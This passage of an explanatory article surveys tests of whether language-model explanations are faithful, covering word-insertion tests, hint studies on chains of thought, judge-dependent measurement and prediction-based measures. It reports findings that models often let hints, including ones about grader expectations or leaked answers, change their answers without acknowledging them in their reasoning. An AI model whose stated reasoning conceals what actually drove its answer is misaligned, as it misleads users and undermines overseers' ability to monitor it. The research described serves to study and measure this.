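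The 2025 experiments covered 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the scores rose with task accuracy.

Large models still fail in individual cases. Qwen 2.5 72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. After *greyish* was inserted before *building*, it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The second explanation does not indicate that adding the building's colour changed the answer.

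The choice of tasks may also partly explain the higher scores. Siegel and colleagues note that on common-sense questions, the reasoning a person would find plausible is often also the best way to get the right answer. A model that has learned to write plausible explanations can therefore mention the right words without describing how it reached its decision.

Random insertions can produce odd sentences too, such as one about "a takeout person" in front of a brick wall. The 2025 experiments kept only the 5% that another language model rated most natural. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead uses GPT to write 20 coherent insertions for each text.

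### When the inserted word changes how other words are read

The main criticism of the test is that the inserted word may affect the label only indirectly, by changing how the model interprets the other words. Perhaps *greyish* led Qwen to interpret the building as seen from outside, and Qwen then relied on the sweeping, the reason given in its explanation.

Two more invented classifiers show the difference. Both score *superb* +3 and *thin* −1, and both flip their decision when *admittedly* is inserted before *thin*. In the first, *admittedly* scores 0 but changes the score of *thin* to −4. In the second, *admittedly* scores −3 and the score of *thin* stays at −1.

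| Text | *Admittedly* changes the score of *thin* | *Admittedly* has its own score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the plot is thin but the acting is superb | +2, positive | +2, positive |
| the plot is admittedly thin but the acting is superb | −1, negative | −1, negative |
| the plot is admittedly but the acting is superb | +3, positive | 0, negative |

Suppose the explanation of the second text is "negative, because the plot is thin". For the first classifier, this correctly names the only word with a negative score but doesn't explain why that score is so low. For the second, it omits the word that contributed most to the negative decision. The explanation fails the insertion test in both cases. Deleting *thin*, as in the last row, distinguishes the two classifiers, but the test doesn't include this step.

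Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because inserting it changed the label. They expect such cases to be rare and left checking this to later work. Their argument is convincing if the reader wants to know what the decision depends on, but weaker if the reader only asks why the text is negative. The model is given only the altered text, with nothing to mark which word is new, so an explanation that omits the word may be incomplete but otherwise accurate.

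Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more broadly that tests based only on inputs and outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Siegel and colleagues answer that a change in the output shows that the model's reasoning depends on the inserted word in that context. They are right, but the change doesn't show how the word affected the output.

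A flip could also be unrelated to the insertion, because language models can give different answers to the same input on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence. Siegel and colleagues reduced this risk by always taking the model's most likely output.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers run a related test on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The test began with Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. They found that these features could change the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

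Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young then tested 12 models whose parameters are publicly available on 498 questions from two exam sets, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, which happened in 10,276 cases with text hints. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

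DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a more lenient judge, so the higher score doesn't show that models have improved since.

Young found almost no relation between a model's size and its score across the 12 models, which differed in training as well as size. This is compatible with the trend that Siegel and colleagues found within model families. The two OLMo models scored 56.9% with 7 billion parameters and 81.0% with 32 billion, but QwQ, also with 32 billion, scored only 56.3%.

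By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned hints at an average rate of 87.5%, compared with 28.6% for the final answer. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the models were asked only to select one answer, so a short reply without reasons may have been enough. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

### Who decides what counts as a mention

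The result depends heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% mentioned the hint. When three language models also voted on the cases without a match, the figure rose to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave the 69.7% above. The table compares the last two methods.

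| Hint | Phrases, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data contain the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint because the reasoning often mentions the professor's view without presenting it as the basis for the answer. The phrase search counts these mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The choice of method also affects the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. Young doesn't claim that any of the methods is correct, and had no human labels to compare them with.

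With LIME or Anchors, by contrast, a program can settle whether a word is on the list by looking for it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation that omits a hint may also be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this with three small models whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Generating more chains made little difference when the hint was in hidden data or in black squares marking an answer.

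The high figure is weaker evidence about a single explanation, which is all a reader normally gets. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention. The contrast between hints is more informative, because it shows that Gemma sometimes writes about the professor but hardly ever about the other two hints.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the rate reached as high as 60%. The hint had apparently worked partly through the written reasoning, much as *admittedly* works through *thin*. This check is only possible when the model writes its reasoning before the answer, since an explanation written afterward cannot have influenced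 the answer.

### Predicting the answer on a changed input

Another approach avoids the question of what counts as a mention by testing whether the explanation helps predict the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second language model sees a question, the first model's answer and a changed version of the question. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed version, once with the explanation and once without:

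gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

This test uses the design of Hase and Bansal's student study, with a language model in place of the students. It is also the closest equivalent of an anchor's precision for prose explanations, since it measures how often a reader who follows the explanation is right. But the gain also depends on the reader, whereas precision doesn't, because anyone can apply an anchor's rule in the same way.

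*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. The size of the improvement varied with how the changed questions were made.
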